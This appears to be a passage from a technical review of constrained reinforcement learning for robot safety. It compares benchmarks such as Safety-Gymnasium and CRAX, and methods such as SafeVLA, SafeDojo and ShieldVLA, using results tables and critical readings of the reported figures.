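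These figures are hard to judge because nobody knew the highest return a robot could earn within the limit. PPO's return is a poor substitute, because PPO ignores the limit. Keeping 24% of PPO's return would be a good result if the best possible policy within the limit kept 30%, but a very poor one if it kept 95%. Ray and colleagues also warn that they tuned the settings by hand and that the scores may not be the best each method can do.

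### Safety-Gymnasium

Other researchers soon built similar benchmarks. The 2022 survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* lists Bullet Safety Gym, which uses a different physics simulator and has more robots and tasks, and Safe Control Gym, which is based on classical control problems.

The most direct successor is *Safety-Gymnasium*, from 2023. Safety Gym depended on software that its developers had stopped supporting after 2021. The new version replaced that software, kept the old robots and tasks, and added many more, including a racing car, a four-legged robot called Ant, tasks for several controllers at once, and tasks in which a robot sees only through a camera. The paper tests 16 algorithms in 54 environments, again with a limit of 25.

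Many of the new tasks have nothing to do with contact. In the Velocity tasks, a robot runs in the open and incurs a cost for going too fast. PPO-Lagrangian did well on these, cutting the cost by 98% while losing 45% of the reward. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the tasks reward speed and a robot has to give up some of that reward to obey the limit.

The Goal task is closer to the subject here. The next table shows how PPO did with the four robots that roll or walk, and the highest return that any of eight constrained algorithms earned while staying within the limit. Level 2 has more hazards and, under Safety Gym's rules, also a cost for hitting vases:

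| Robot and level | PPO's return | PPO's cost | Best return within the limit | Share of PPO's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, level 1 | 32.6 | 58.9 | 18.5 | 57% |
| Car, level 2 | 31.6 | 215.7 | 3.3 | 10% |
| Racecar, level 1 | 11.3 | 106.4 | 13.4 | 119% |
| Racecar, level 2 | 9.6 | 158.3 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Ant, level 1 | 82.0 | 45.3 | 23.4 | 29% |
| Ant, level 2 | 86.1 | 165.6 | 4.4 | 5% |
| Doggo, level 1 | 43.1 | 57.1 | 12.7 | 30% |
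| Doggo, level 2 | 42.0 | 123.3 | 0.3 | 1% |

Choosing the best of eight algorithms after seeing the results favors the constrained algorithms, and five different algorithms produced the eight winning scores. Even so, no constrained algorithm kept much more than a tenth of PPO's return at level 2. On Doggo, seven of the eight algorithms had a cost of exactly zero and a return below 0.1, so the robots almost certainly stayed near where they started. Four years after Safety Gym, the hardest version of the Goal task was still unsolved.

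The racing car is an exception at level 1, where TRPO-Lagrangian earned a higher return than PPO with less than a fifth of its cost. A cost limit cannot raise the best possible return, so PPO must have found a poor policy. This is another reason to be careful with scores given as a percentage of PPO's.

Whether an algorithm stays within its cost limit can also depend on the implementation. *Safety-Gymnasium* compares its own version of PPO-Lagrangian with OpenAI's, using the Point robot at level 1 of Goal. OpenAI's version kept 66% of PPO's return with a cost 23% below the limit, while Safety-Gymnasium's kept 47% and exceeded the limit by 50%.

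### Learning to predict the cost

An algorithm that learns only from fresh experience has to keep doing unsafe things to learn about them. Ray and colleagues had therefore expected methods that reuse past experience, or that learn to predict what will happen, to do better.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on Safety-Gymnasium. Its method trains a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the robot will sense next, along with the reward and the cost. The robot can then practise on predicted episodes instead of simulated ones. In one version, the policy trains on predicted sequences of 15 steps, with a Lagrange multiplier on the predicted cost. In two others, the robot uses the world model during the task. At every step, it compares many possible sequences of movements, keeps those with a low predicted cost and picks from the ones with the highest predicted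 return.

SafeDreamer reports results on five tasks in which the robot had only camera images, with 2 million training steps and five runs for each task. The version trained on imagined sequences earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier constrained method with a world model, at 94.3% lower cost. On the level 1 Goal and Push tasks with the Point robot, SafeDreamer matched the return of DreamerV3, a world-model method that ignores the cost, while keeping its own cost close to zero.

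This is the best evidence that Safety Gym's tasks did not make the low returns of 2019 unavoidable. At least on the two easy tasks, a robot could avoid nearly all the cost and give up almost no reward. However, hitting the single vase or pillar in those tasks adds no cost. The robot had learned to steer around circles on the floor, and the result does not show that it would avoid contact with as little loss of reward.

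In Button, which has moving gremlins, the robot that planned during the task earned more reward than the one that only practised on imagined sequences. Huang and colleagues suggest that planning let it predict where the gremlins would go next. Planning did worse in Push, where the best policy was to wedge the front of the robot into a gap in the box, which made the box easy to push quickly. Short plans seldom found this trick.

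### CRAX

By 2026, computing time was the main obstacle to better comparisons. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in June, runs all simulation and training on graphics processors. It simulates up to about a million steps per second, 25 to 180 times the highest rate the team measured for Safety-Gymnasium. They estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks on one processor, would have taken nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

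CRAX has eight tasks with three levels each. Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity are based on Safety-Gymnasium but have harder settings, so scores from the two benchmarks cannot be compared. In the four new tasks, a humanoid must walk under a low ceiling, a two-legged robot must avoid zones on its path, a six-legged robot must walk with some feet off the ground, and a two-jointed arm must reach a target without crossing flat hazards.

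Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and seven methods that take the cost into account, with ten runs of 500 million steps in each case. The table shows part of the results for the Point robot in the Goal task. The fixed penalty subtracts one point of reward for each unit of cost. FOCOPS, like CPO, restricts how far each update can change the policy, while Sauté gives the policy its remaining allowance as an input:

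| Algorithm | Level 1 return | Cost | Level 2 return | Cost | Level 3 return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | 30.0 | 97.3 | 25.7 | 192.7 |
| Fixed penalty | 27.1 | 10.2 | 23.5 | 50.2 | 14.8 | 87.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | 16.7 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | 64.1 | 23.4 | 56.0 | 23.5 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | 73.3 | 24.6 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
| Sauté | 33.9 | 94.0 | 61.3 | 126.9 | 52.7 | 191.0 |

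At level 1, where the robot can drive through every hazard, PPO-Lagrangian kept 94% of PPO's return at a quarter of the cost. Tomilin and colleagues also plotted the routes that robots took. In one episode, a robot trained with PPO drove through the hazards and reached 33 goals. Another, trained with CRPO, which switches between raising the return and lowering the cost, went round most of the hazards and still reached 31.

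Levels 2 and 3 add eight solid obstacles. PPO-Lagrangian kept its cost within the limit on both levels, and below a third of the limit at level 2, but lost much of its return. P3O and FOCOPS achieved more than twice PPO's return at a fraction of its cost. PPO's low return is more likely to reflect poor training than harm from collisions, because Sauté also achieved twice PPO's return even though its cost at level 2 was about five times the limit.

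The fixed-penalty results show why it is hard to choose a weight in advance. A weight of 1 was more than enough at level 1, where the cost was 10.2, but far too small at level 3, where the cost was 87.5. Across all eight tasks, the fixed penalty met the cost limit in 88% of cases at level 1 and 25% at level 3. PPO-Lagrangian met it in 96% of cases across all three levels.

No algorithm was best on every task. Out of 24 combinations of task and level, P3O had the highest return within the limit in eight, FOCOPS in six and PPO-Lagrangian in only two. FOCOPS did well with a rolling point or an arm but often failed with legged robots. On the easiest Velocity task, a humanoid trained with FOCOPS scored 228 points, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian and 5,376 for PPO without a limit. When the six-legged robot had to keep four of its feet off the ground, every method that met the limit scored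 close to zero. That task may be impossible within the limit, or the robots may have learned to stand still, as Doggo did.

These counts depend on a sharp cut-off. FOCOPS counts as a failure at level 1 of Goal because its cost was 25.1, just 0.1 over the limit.

### How far to trust the rankings

CRAX is fast enough that Tomilin and colleagues could check how much these comparisons depend on luck. They repeated all the level 1 experiments 20 times and calculated the margin of error that fewer runs would have given for the average score. With three runs, the number that Ray and colleagues used, the margin of error was about 40% of the average. With five runs it was 22%, and it shrank slowly as more runs were added. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree closely, which made the result look more certain than it was.

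The Safety Gym averages are more reliable than this suggests, because each combines 54 runs. The gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is too large to be chance. The gap between PPO-Lagrangian (24%) and TRPO-Lagrangian (33%) is less certain, and results for a single environment are less certain still.

Settings unrelated to safety can matter more than the choice of algorithm. PPO has a setting, the clip, that limits how much each update can change the policy. In the Push task, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the return of PPO-Lagrangian from 25 to 81, while the cost stayed just below 25. That put it ahead of FOCOPS, whose return was about twice PPO-Lagrangian's before the change.

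So at least some of the inactivity in constrained robots comes from poor training rather than the limit. It is hard to say how much, because PPO without a limit might also improve with a lower clip, and Tomilin and colleagues tried these settings on only three tasks, with three runs each.

They also tested the remedy that worked in the kitchens, learning the task first and adding the safety requirement later. They trained a robot with PPO at level 3 for half the usual time, then switched to a constrained algorithm. This helped the two-legged robot, which otherwise became too cautious, on the path with forbidden zones. It made no difference in the Goal task. With the arm, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit, probably because the habits from the first stage were hard to undo. This order of training is therefore worth trying, but it is not a general solution.

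Robots that relied on camera images did worse on both return and cost. In five of the eight tasks, no algorithm the researchers tried with camera images learned anything useful, including PPO without a limit. Tomilin and colleagues did not test methods with a world model, so their finding does not contradict the results of *SafeDreamer*.

### Simple bodies, yes-or-no costs and average limits

The newer suites address some objections to Safety Gym better than others. *Safety-Gymnasium* criticises the original for having only three robots and scenery limited to basic geometric shapes. Its additions include more detailed scenes and a pair of robot hands that throw and catch a ball. But the hand tasks assign a cost for bending the fingers too far, not for hitting something. In CRAX, the arm moves above flat hazards it cannot bump into. Neither task resembles an arm reaching past a bottle to pick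 up a bowl.

Loose objects are also rare. In Safety Gym, vases are the only obstacles that a robot can push aside. The solid obstacles in CRAX's Goal task block the robot's way, so pushing them is not a shortcut. Avoiding them shows that a robot can steer round a wall or a pillar, but not whether it would steer round a light chair that it could push aside.

Safety Gym's yes-or-no cost ignores how hard a robot hits something, so a short, hard shove is penalised less than a long, gentle push. Designers can change the cost function, but the standard environments all use this one. CRAX introduces graded costs in several tasks, which better measure how far a robot strays into a forbidden area. Driving through the middle of a round hazard is penalised more heavily than clipping its edge, and a humanoid's penalty grows the higher it rises above the ceiling limit. Collisions with solid obstacles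 still have a fixed cost per step, however hard the robot hits them.

All three suites report whether a robot meets the limit on average. A limit of this kind let the robot ram the chair in a quarter of its episodes. Tomilin and colleagues list their reliance on average cost as a limitation, but other researchers could use the same tasks to test stricter limits. The simplest improvement would be to publish how the cost varies between episodes.

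### A warning before the collision

A contact cost also stays at zero until the robot hits something, so it gives no direct warning. Hao's proximity term gave an earlier signal, but it relied on distances, which are harder to measure with a camera than in a simulator.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried to get that signal from images. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, without further training, and gave it phrases such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Scores for safe descriptions added a small bonus to the reward, while scores for dangerous ones went into the update of the Lagrange multiplier. The policy did not take the images as input.

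Their main test used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, at three levels with increasing traffic and larger maps. They also tested a car in Bullet Safety Gym that had to reach a goal among puddles and a moving box. They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the limit, which catches the rare, very bad episodes that an average can hide:

| Test | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP scores | 95% interval for the change, in points |
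|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The catastrophe rate clearly fell only in the hardest driving test. It hardly changed in the two intermediate tests and more than doubled in the easiest one, though that last comparison used only three training runs per method.

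The 12-point improvement on the hard level is also uncertain. When Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies with the same settings, its catastrophe rate differed from the first set's by about 8 points, so the true gain could be much smaller. Some of the gain may come from cars driving less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. But the average return rose, so inactivity probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

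The multiplier could not have used advance warning of a collision, even from a perfect detector. The program averaged the danger scores over a whole batch of training before it updated the multiplier, and an average does not preserve the order of events. The scores were also too small to matter. On a track where the researchers measured their effect, the scores tightened the limit of 25 by about 0.001. Any change on the hard level must therefore have come from the bonus in the reward.

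Tetteh and Fleming then checked whether CLIP's scores rose before a collision. They used the Formula One task from Safety-Gymnasium, in which a racing car drives round a track with barriers, and looked at the 1 to 40 steps before each contact. They measured how often a moment shortly before contact had a higher score than a moment with no contact coming. A useful warning would do better than 50%, the rate expected by chance. Every result was between 15% and 50%, so scores for the dangerous phrases were, if anything, lower just before contact.

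The test is seriously limited because none of the cars could drive the track. In 1,000 episodes, no policy completed even the first of seven stages, and the policies with the lowest costs were mostly those that travelled the shortest distance. CLIP might do better with a car that approaches barriers at speed on a normal lap. The researchers did not run this check in MetaDrive, so it is unknown whether the scores gave any warning in the one test where catastrophes became less common.

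## Does constrained training work on current robot models?

Unlike Safety Gym's robots, most current robot models learn their tasks from demonstrations before any cost applies, so a limit on contact does not have to compete with learning to move. Fan and colleagues reduced pushing in such a model without a limit, by training it on pairs of safe and unsafe runs. Three other projects trained VLA models with an explicit cost limit, and a fourth did the same for the controller of an arm that works near people.

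### A household robot under a cost limit

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a simulated household robot with wheels and an arm. They started from SPOC, a model trained to copy expert movements in simulated homes. SPOC receives images from two cameras and a written instruction, then picks one of 20 actions, such as driving 20 centimetres or extending the arm.

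Their benchmark, Safety-CHORES, has three tasks. The robot has to find an object somewhere in a home, pick up an object in front of it, or do both in turn. The benchmark counts five kinds of unsafe event:

| Event | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Corner | A collision where the robot can reach little of the surrounding floor |
| Blind spot | A collision with something the robot saw earlier but no longer has in view |
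| Fragile collection | Touching and disturbing an object in a dense group |
| Critical point | Disturbing an object that was already unstable, even indirectly |
| Dangerous equipment | Touching and disturbing an item on a list of hazards, such as a handsaw |

To find unstable objects, the program gives every object a very light push, records which ones move and puts them all back. The rule for fragile collections depends only on how closely objects stand together, so it would cover a row of tin cans but not a single wine glass. Each event adds 1 to the cost, however severe it is.

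These rules don't penalize a robot for hitting a chair in plain view in the middle of a room. This gap may be small in practice. When Zhang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 propose new categories from recordings of unsafe runs, the original five rules caught at least 95% of the events in each category, including every collision with a wall.

The training program sums the five costs and adjusts a single multiplier. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, an earlier method that trains the same starting model on task reward alone. In the search task, FLaRe settled at 11.6 unsafe events per episode, so the limit was 2.3. The cost fell below this limit within about the first million of 15 million training steps and stayed there. A limit chosen this way is easy to set, but it is based on the behavior of a robot trained without safety costs rather than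 on how many collisions a household would accept.

The table shows success rates and average costs in homes that were not part of the training:

| Training | Search: success | Cost | Pick up: success | Cost | Fetch: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only (SPOC) | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| Task reward only (FLaRe) | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
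| Task reward with a cost penalty | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| Cost limit (SafeVLA) | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

Training on task reward alone tripled safety violations on the fetch task. Part of the increase may have come from robots getting further into the task and so having more to hit, but nothing in the reward discouraged collisions.

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA cut the cost by 83.58% compared with FLaRe and raised success by 3.85%. Both figures follow from the table. The three costs add up to 62.8 for FLaRe and 10.3 for SafeVLA, and the fetch task accounts for two thirds of the difference. The gain in success is relative: the average rose from 78% to 81%, or three percentage points. (Elsewhere Zhang and colleagues give SafeVLA's fetch cost as 8.98 instead of 8.08. That would lower the overall cut to about 82% and put the robot slightly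 above a fifth of FLaRe's cost.)

The limit also worked better than a penalty. Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed penalty weights, and none that kept the cost within the limit matched SafeVLA's success rate. The training homes mattered too. When the researchers used the same algorithm to train the robot in single rooms without the hazardous arrangements, the search cost was 5.0 and success fell to 64.5%.

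### What the robot stopped hitting

A breakdown of the cost, which appears to come from the search task, shows where the saving came from:

| Event | FLaRe | SafeVLA | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.790 | 0.535 | 71% |
| Blind spot | 3.730 | 1.090 | 26% |
| Fragile collection | 0.250 | 0.025 | 2% |
| Critical point | 0.220 | 0.055 | 2% |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.065 | none (cost rose) |

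Nearly all of the reduction therefore comes from less contact, mostly with walls, doors and furniture. Disturbing groups of objects or unstable ones, the closest thing here to knocking over a vase, accounts for under 4%. Collisions in blind spots can also involve movable objects, such as a scooter in one recorded run. The robot did knock fewer things over, as a separate count of falling objects decreased from 0.68 to 0.19 per episode.

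Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all five categories, which is true compared with SPOC but not with FLaRe. Contact with dangerous equipment was rarer under FLaRe, although both numbers are small, equivalent to 4 events in 200 episodes for FLaRe and 13 for SafeVLA.

A robot that drives into the same wall 20 times adds 20 to its corner cost, so some of the reduction in cost probably comes from robots that no longer get stuck. This would also explain why success rose. With FLaRe, episodes with a high cost were more likely to fail, which suggests much of the contact was not helping the robot.

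SafeVLA's cost stayed low in scenes where almost no robot could succeed, averaging 2.2 compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, partly because its robot often stopped moving after a while. SafeVLA was less reliable when the homes looked different. New colours on the walls and floors raised its fetch cost to 15.3, nearly twice the original figure, and a combination of new colours, lighting and materials raised its search cost to 3.2, above the training limit.

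Zhang and colleagues also ran a policy for the pick-up task on a real pair of arms with robotic hands. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they don't give the number of runs or a collision rate. A separate program first converted the camera images into object positions, so the test gives little evidence of whether the policy could avoid obstacles from raw images.

### Practising inside a video model

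SafeVLA learned by colliding with things in a simulator, while *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA model on predicted video. Its developers trained Wan 2.2, a general video generator, to predict what a robot's camera would show after a given series of movements. They used 1,500 recorded runs for each of SafeLIBERO's four groups of tasks, half of which included collisions.

Two smaller networks rate the predictions. One uses the predicted images to estimate whether the task is succeeding. The other uses the video model's internal state and the next eight planned movements to estimate the chance of touching an obstacle at each step. On recordings not used in training, this second network scored a step with contact higher than one without in 91% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the group of tasks.

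To improve the policy, the program generates 16 imagined attempts from the same starting image. It gives each attempt a task score and a cost, which is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. A long stretch of safe movement therefore cannot dilute a dangerous moment. The program then compares each attempt with the other 15:

advantage = task score relative to the group − η × cost relative to the group

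Attempts with a higher advantage become more likely. Here η is a Lagrange multiplier, and the limit on the average cost is 0.2.

All the methods in the next table started from the same OpenVLA-OFT model, which the developers had first trained on collision-free demonstrations. They trained only with obstacles close to the target object, so the tests with an obstacle in the arm's path show how well each method copes with a new arrangement. PPO is the model-free method without a cost, and AEGIS is the barrier-based safety layer that corrects movements during the run. The collision-free rates are averages of the developers' results for individual tasks:

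| Method | Near target: completed | No collision | Both | In path: completed | No collision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.1% | 63.9% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 70.6% | 43.4% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 81.5% | 28.5% | 33.1% | 88.5% | 30.5% |
| PPO | 54.1% | 61.4% | 39.9% | 52.1% | 70.4% | 43.3% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 75.9% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 72.8% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 73.8% | 49.6% |

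With obstacles near the target, SafeDojo safely completed 8 percentage points more of its runs than SafeVLA. Its collision-free rate was only 1.5 points higher, so most of the gain came from completing more tasks. It also spent fewer steps per run in contact, 10.6 compared with 16.1 for SafeVLA and 18.2 for the model trained only on demonstrations. With obstacles in the path, the two methods safely completed the same share of runs, and SafeDojo collided slightly more often.

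The demonstrations may have mattered more than any of the later training. When Hu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT without such demonstrations, it avoided collisions in about 11% of runs. In this study, the model avoided them in 67% of runs across both kinds of obstacle before reinforcement learning began. The two teams may have detected collisions differently, but the gap is several times larger than any improvement from the cost limit.

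The results for AEGIS also conflict. Its developers, Hu and colleagues, found that it raised another model's success rate by about 10 points, but in this test it lowered success by 20 points. AEGIS may suit one model better than the other, or the SafeDojo team may have set it up less well than its developers did.

The adaptive multiplier η still needed a well-chosen starting value. On one task, starting at 0.2 gave 58% safe success, while 0.1 gave 38% and 0.6 gave 26%. Training made only 20 to 100 updates, and each one changed η very little. For example, an update with a cost of 0.1 lowers η by 0.005. On the same task, keeping η fixed at 0.3 gave 46% safe success, compared with 48% when it could adapt.

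The developers then tested the methods on real Franka arms, with a box in the way. There were five tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster, and ten runs of each per method. They adapted the models with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so every example of a collision came from simulation. The next table includes WoVR, which also trains inside a video model but has no cost for contact:

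| Method | Completed, of 50 runs | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 10 | 5 |
| AEGIS | 9 | 8 |
| PPO | 18 | 7 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 |
| WoVR | 33 | 11 |
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 |

WoVR touched the box in two thirds of its successful runs, and SafeDojo touched it in 3 of 38. PPO and SafeVLA, which train without a video model, show the same pattern. This is the best evidence from these four projects that a contact cost changes what a real robot does. But fifty runs is a small sample, and the developers do not report how often the robots touched the box in failed runs.

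### Switching between the task and recovery

SafeVLA and SafeDojo both limit an average. Tayal and Nambi object that a policy can stay within such a limit and still have occasional serious violations. They also argue that a multiplier applied in every situation makes a robot too cautious where there is nothing to avoid. Hu and colleagues add that a model trained this way has no way to enforce a boundary while it is running.

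Tayal and Nambi's ShieldVLA uses its estimate of the lowest future safety margin to switch between two training modes. If the estimate is above a threshold, the program trains the policy on task reward alone. Otherwise it ignores the task and shifts the policy toward movements with a better margin, so a robot about to hit a chair learns only how to avoid the collision. The switch exists only during training, so the finished model has no safety mechanism at run time either.

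A multiplier sets the strength of the recovery updates, and it still depends on an average, rising when the mean cost per episode exceeds a budget. As in SafeVLA, the budgets for the two Safety-CHORES tasks were 2.32 and 8.67, about a fifth of FLaRe's cost.

Tayal and Nambi compared the two methods in five simulated tests. They count an episode as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without a single violation:

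| Test | SafeVLA: success | Cost | ShieldVLA: success | Cost | Cut in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car steering past circular obstacles | 22% | 2.66 | 32% | 1.30 | 51% |
| Small wheeled robot driving to a ball | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.90 | 53% |
| Safety-CHORES search | 59% | 1.82 | 68% | 1.44 | 21% |
| Safety-CHORES fetch | 34% | 8.98 | 49% | 5.50 | 39% |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.50 | 74% |

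They report that ShieldVLA cut the cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13. The success figure matches the table, but the five cost cuts average 47%, or 55% if the costs are added up before comparing. In the first two tests, the robot incurs a cost for entering a zone around an obstacle, even without contact, as with Safety Gym's hazards.

SafeVLA's developers reported that it completed 86.5% of searches and 63.7% of fetches, compared with 59% and 34% under Tayal and Nambi's strict definition of success. If the models and test homes are comparable, about a third of its successful searches and nearly half of its successful fetches included an unsafe event. But Tayal and Nambi may not have applied their definition uniformly. Their unconstrained model succeeds in 45% of searches, slightly more than the 43% that Zhang and colleagues report for SPOC with unsafe successes included,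 even though the two models have nearly the same cost.

Tayal and Nambi tested the effect of the switch separately on the small wheeled robot by replacing it with an ordinary penalty that used the same margin estimates and an adaptive weight. Safe success was 54% with the switch and 33% with the penalty, while the cost was 6.9 with the switch and 7.8 with the penalty. The switch therefore helped the robot finish its task more than it reduced violations.

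### Safety labels from another model

ShieldVLA calculates the safety margin for each camera image from ratings by Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. For the wheeled robot, the model rates things such as how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading toward it and how much room is left to manoeuvre. The program adds up the weighted ratings and converts the total to a margin. It calibrates the conversion using only whether anything unsafe happened in each episode.

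These ratings are weak evidence of danger in any single image. In the Safety-CHORES search task, an image from an unsafe episode received a worse rating than one from a safe episode 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This comparison may understate how well the ratings detect danger, because most images from an unsafe episode may show nothing dangerous. In the wheeled-robot test, where the simulator supplied true distances, the corresponding figure for moments just before contact was 51.2%. It rose to 60.8% with two more questions generated by a larger model.

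Tayal and Nambi also trained ShieldVLA with plain collision labels from the simulator:

| Test | Collision labels: success | Cost | Model's ratings: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small wheeled robot | 31% | 2.80 | 54% | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES search | 65% | 1.60 | 68% | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES fetch | 60% | 7.14 | 49% | 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 25% | 1.20 | 45% | 3.50 |

With the ratings, the wheeled robot and the arm succeeded much more often, but the cost more than doubled. In the fetch task, both success and cost fell. Collision labels give no warning before contact, which may make the switch harder to learn, but a designer who cared mainly about avoiding contact would prefer them in two of the four tests.

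### A collision cost on a working arm

Lee and colleagues used P3O to train their controller for the Indy7, a commercial arm, entirely in simulation. The controller, which is not a VLA model, receives a target position for the gripper and a three-dimensional scan from one depth camera.

On the real arm, the trained policy steers directly only when a separate network estimates the chance of a future collision at above 0.8. Below that, a conventional method calculates the joint movements precisely, using the policy's output as a starting point.

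The real arm moved around an obstacle in the middle of the table, and it took a longer detour when the researchers set it to protect the gripper as well. In open space it stopped within about 0.01 millimetres of its target, as calculated from its joint angles. The team also built the controller into a pick-and-place system. These tests show that the controller can run on hardware and react within 10 milliseconds, but Lee and colleagues give no collision rate for the real arm.

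The collision rates come from simulated tests with 50 runs each. The arm never hit a fixed obstacle and always reached its target. It collided in 6% of runs when the obstacle moved at 0.2 metres per second and in 36% at 0.4. An older method, which treats obstacles as if they repelled the arm, collided in 8% and 38% of runs when it used a learned map of distances to obstacles. Given the obstacle's exact position and shape, it collided in only 2% and 18%, so limited vision probably caused many of the collisions at the higher speed.

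Lee and colleagues also found that a collision limit was not much use without good perception. They first trained a network to recognise occupied space and then trained the policy on its output. With the gripper protected, this policy succeeded in 67.3% of simulated episodes, and the arm's body collided in 0.42%. When the same algorithm trained a policy to see and move at the same time, the policy succeeded in 10.0% and collided in 2.51%. Lee and colleagues did not train a policy without the collision cost, so the limit's own effect is unknown.

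### The four methods side by side

The four projects measured contact too differently for a ranking, but the table sets out what each one reported:

| Method | Measure of contact | Comparison method | Contact that remained | Change in success | Tests on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | Unsafe events per episode | 7.1 to 43.4 (FLaRe) | 0.4 to 8.1 | Up 2 to 4 points | A demonstration, no counts |
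| SafeDojo | Runs with a collision, obstacle near target | 36% (demonstrations only) | 27% | Up 12 points | 50 runs |
| ShieldVLA | Violations per episode | 1.8 to 14.6 (SafeVLA) | 1.3 to 6.9 | Up 9 to 20 points, safe successes only | None |
| Collaborative arm | Runs with a collision, moving obstacle | 8% to 38% (older method) | 6% to 36% | Not reported | Demonstrations, no collision rate |

Each team ran its own comparison and chose how to set up the competing methods. SafeVLA is the only one of the four that another team in this group tested on new tasks. In the SafeDojo team's test on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with obstacles near the target, SafeVLA reduced the share of runs with a collision from 36% to 29% and the time in contact by 11%. Both reductions are much smaller than the 84% its developers reported on their own benchmark. The SafeDojo team may have tuned SafeVLA less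 carefully, but SafeLIBERO also offers fewer chances for the kind of improvement SafeVLA made by keeping a wheeled robot out of corners.

None of the three VLA methods lowered average task success, whereas the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym lost most of their return. One likely reason is that the VLA methods start from a model that can already do the task. Another is that contact seldom seems to help in these tests. A robot stuck in a corner gets no closer to its target, and SafeDojo found that collisions blocked the arm, loosened its grip or moved the object it needed. A limit on contact would probably hurt performance more in a room where the robot could save time by pushing a light chair out of the way, but none of the four projects tested that case separately.
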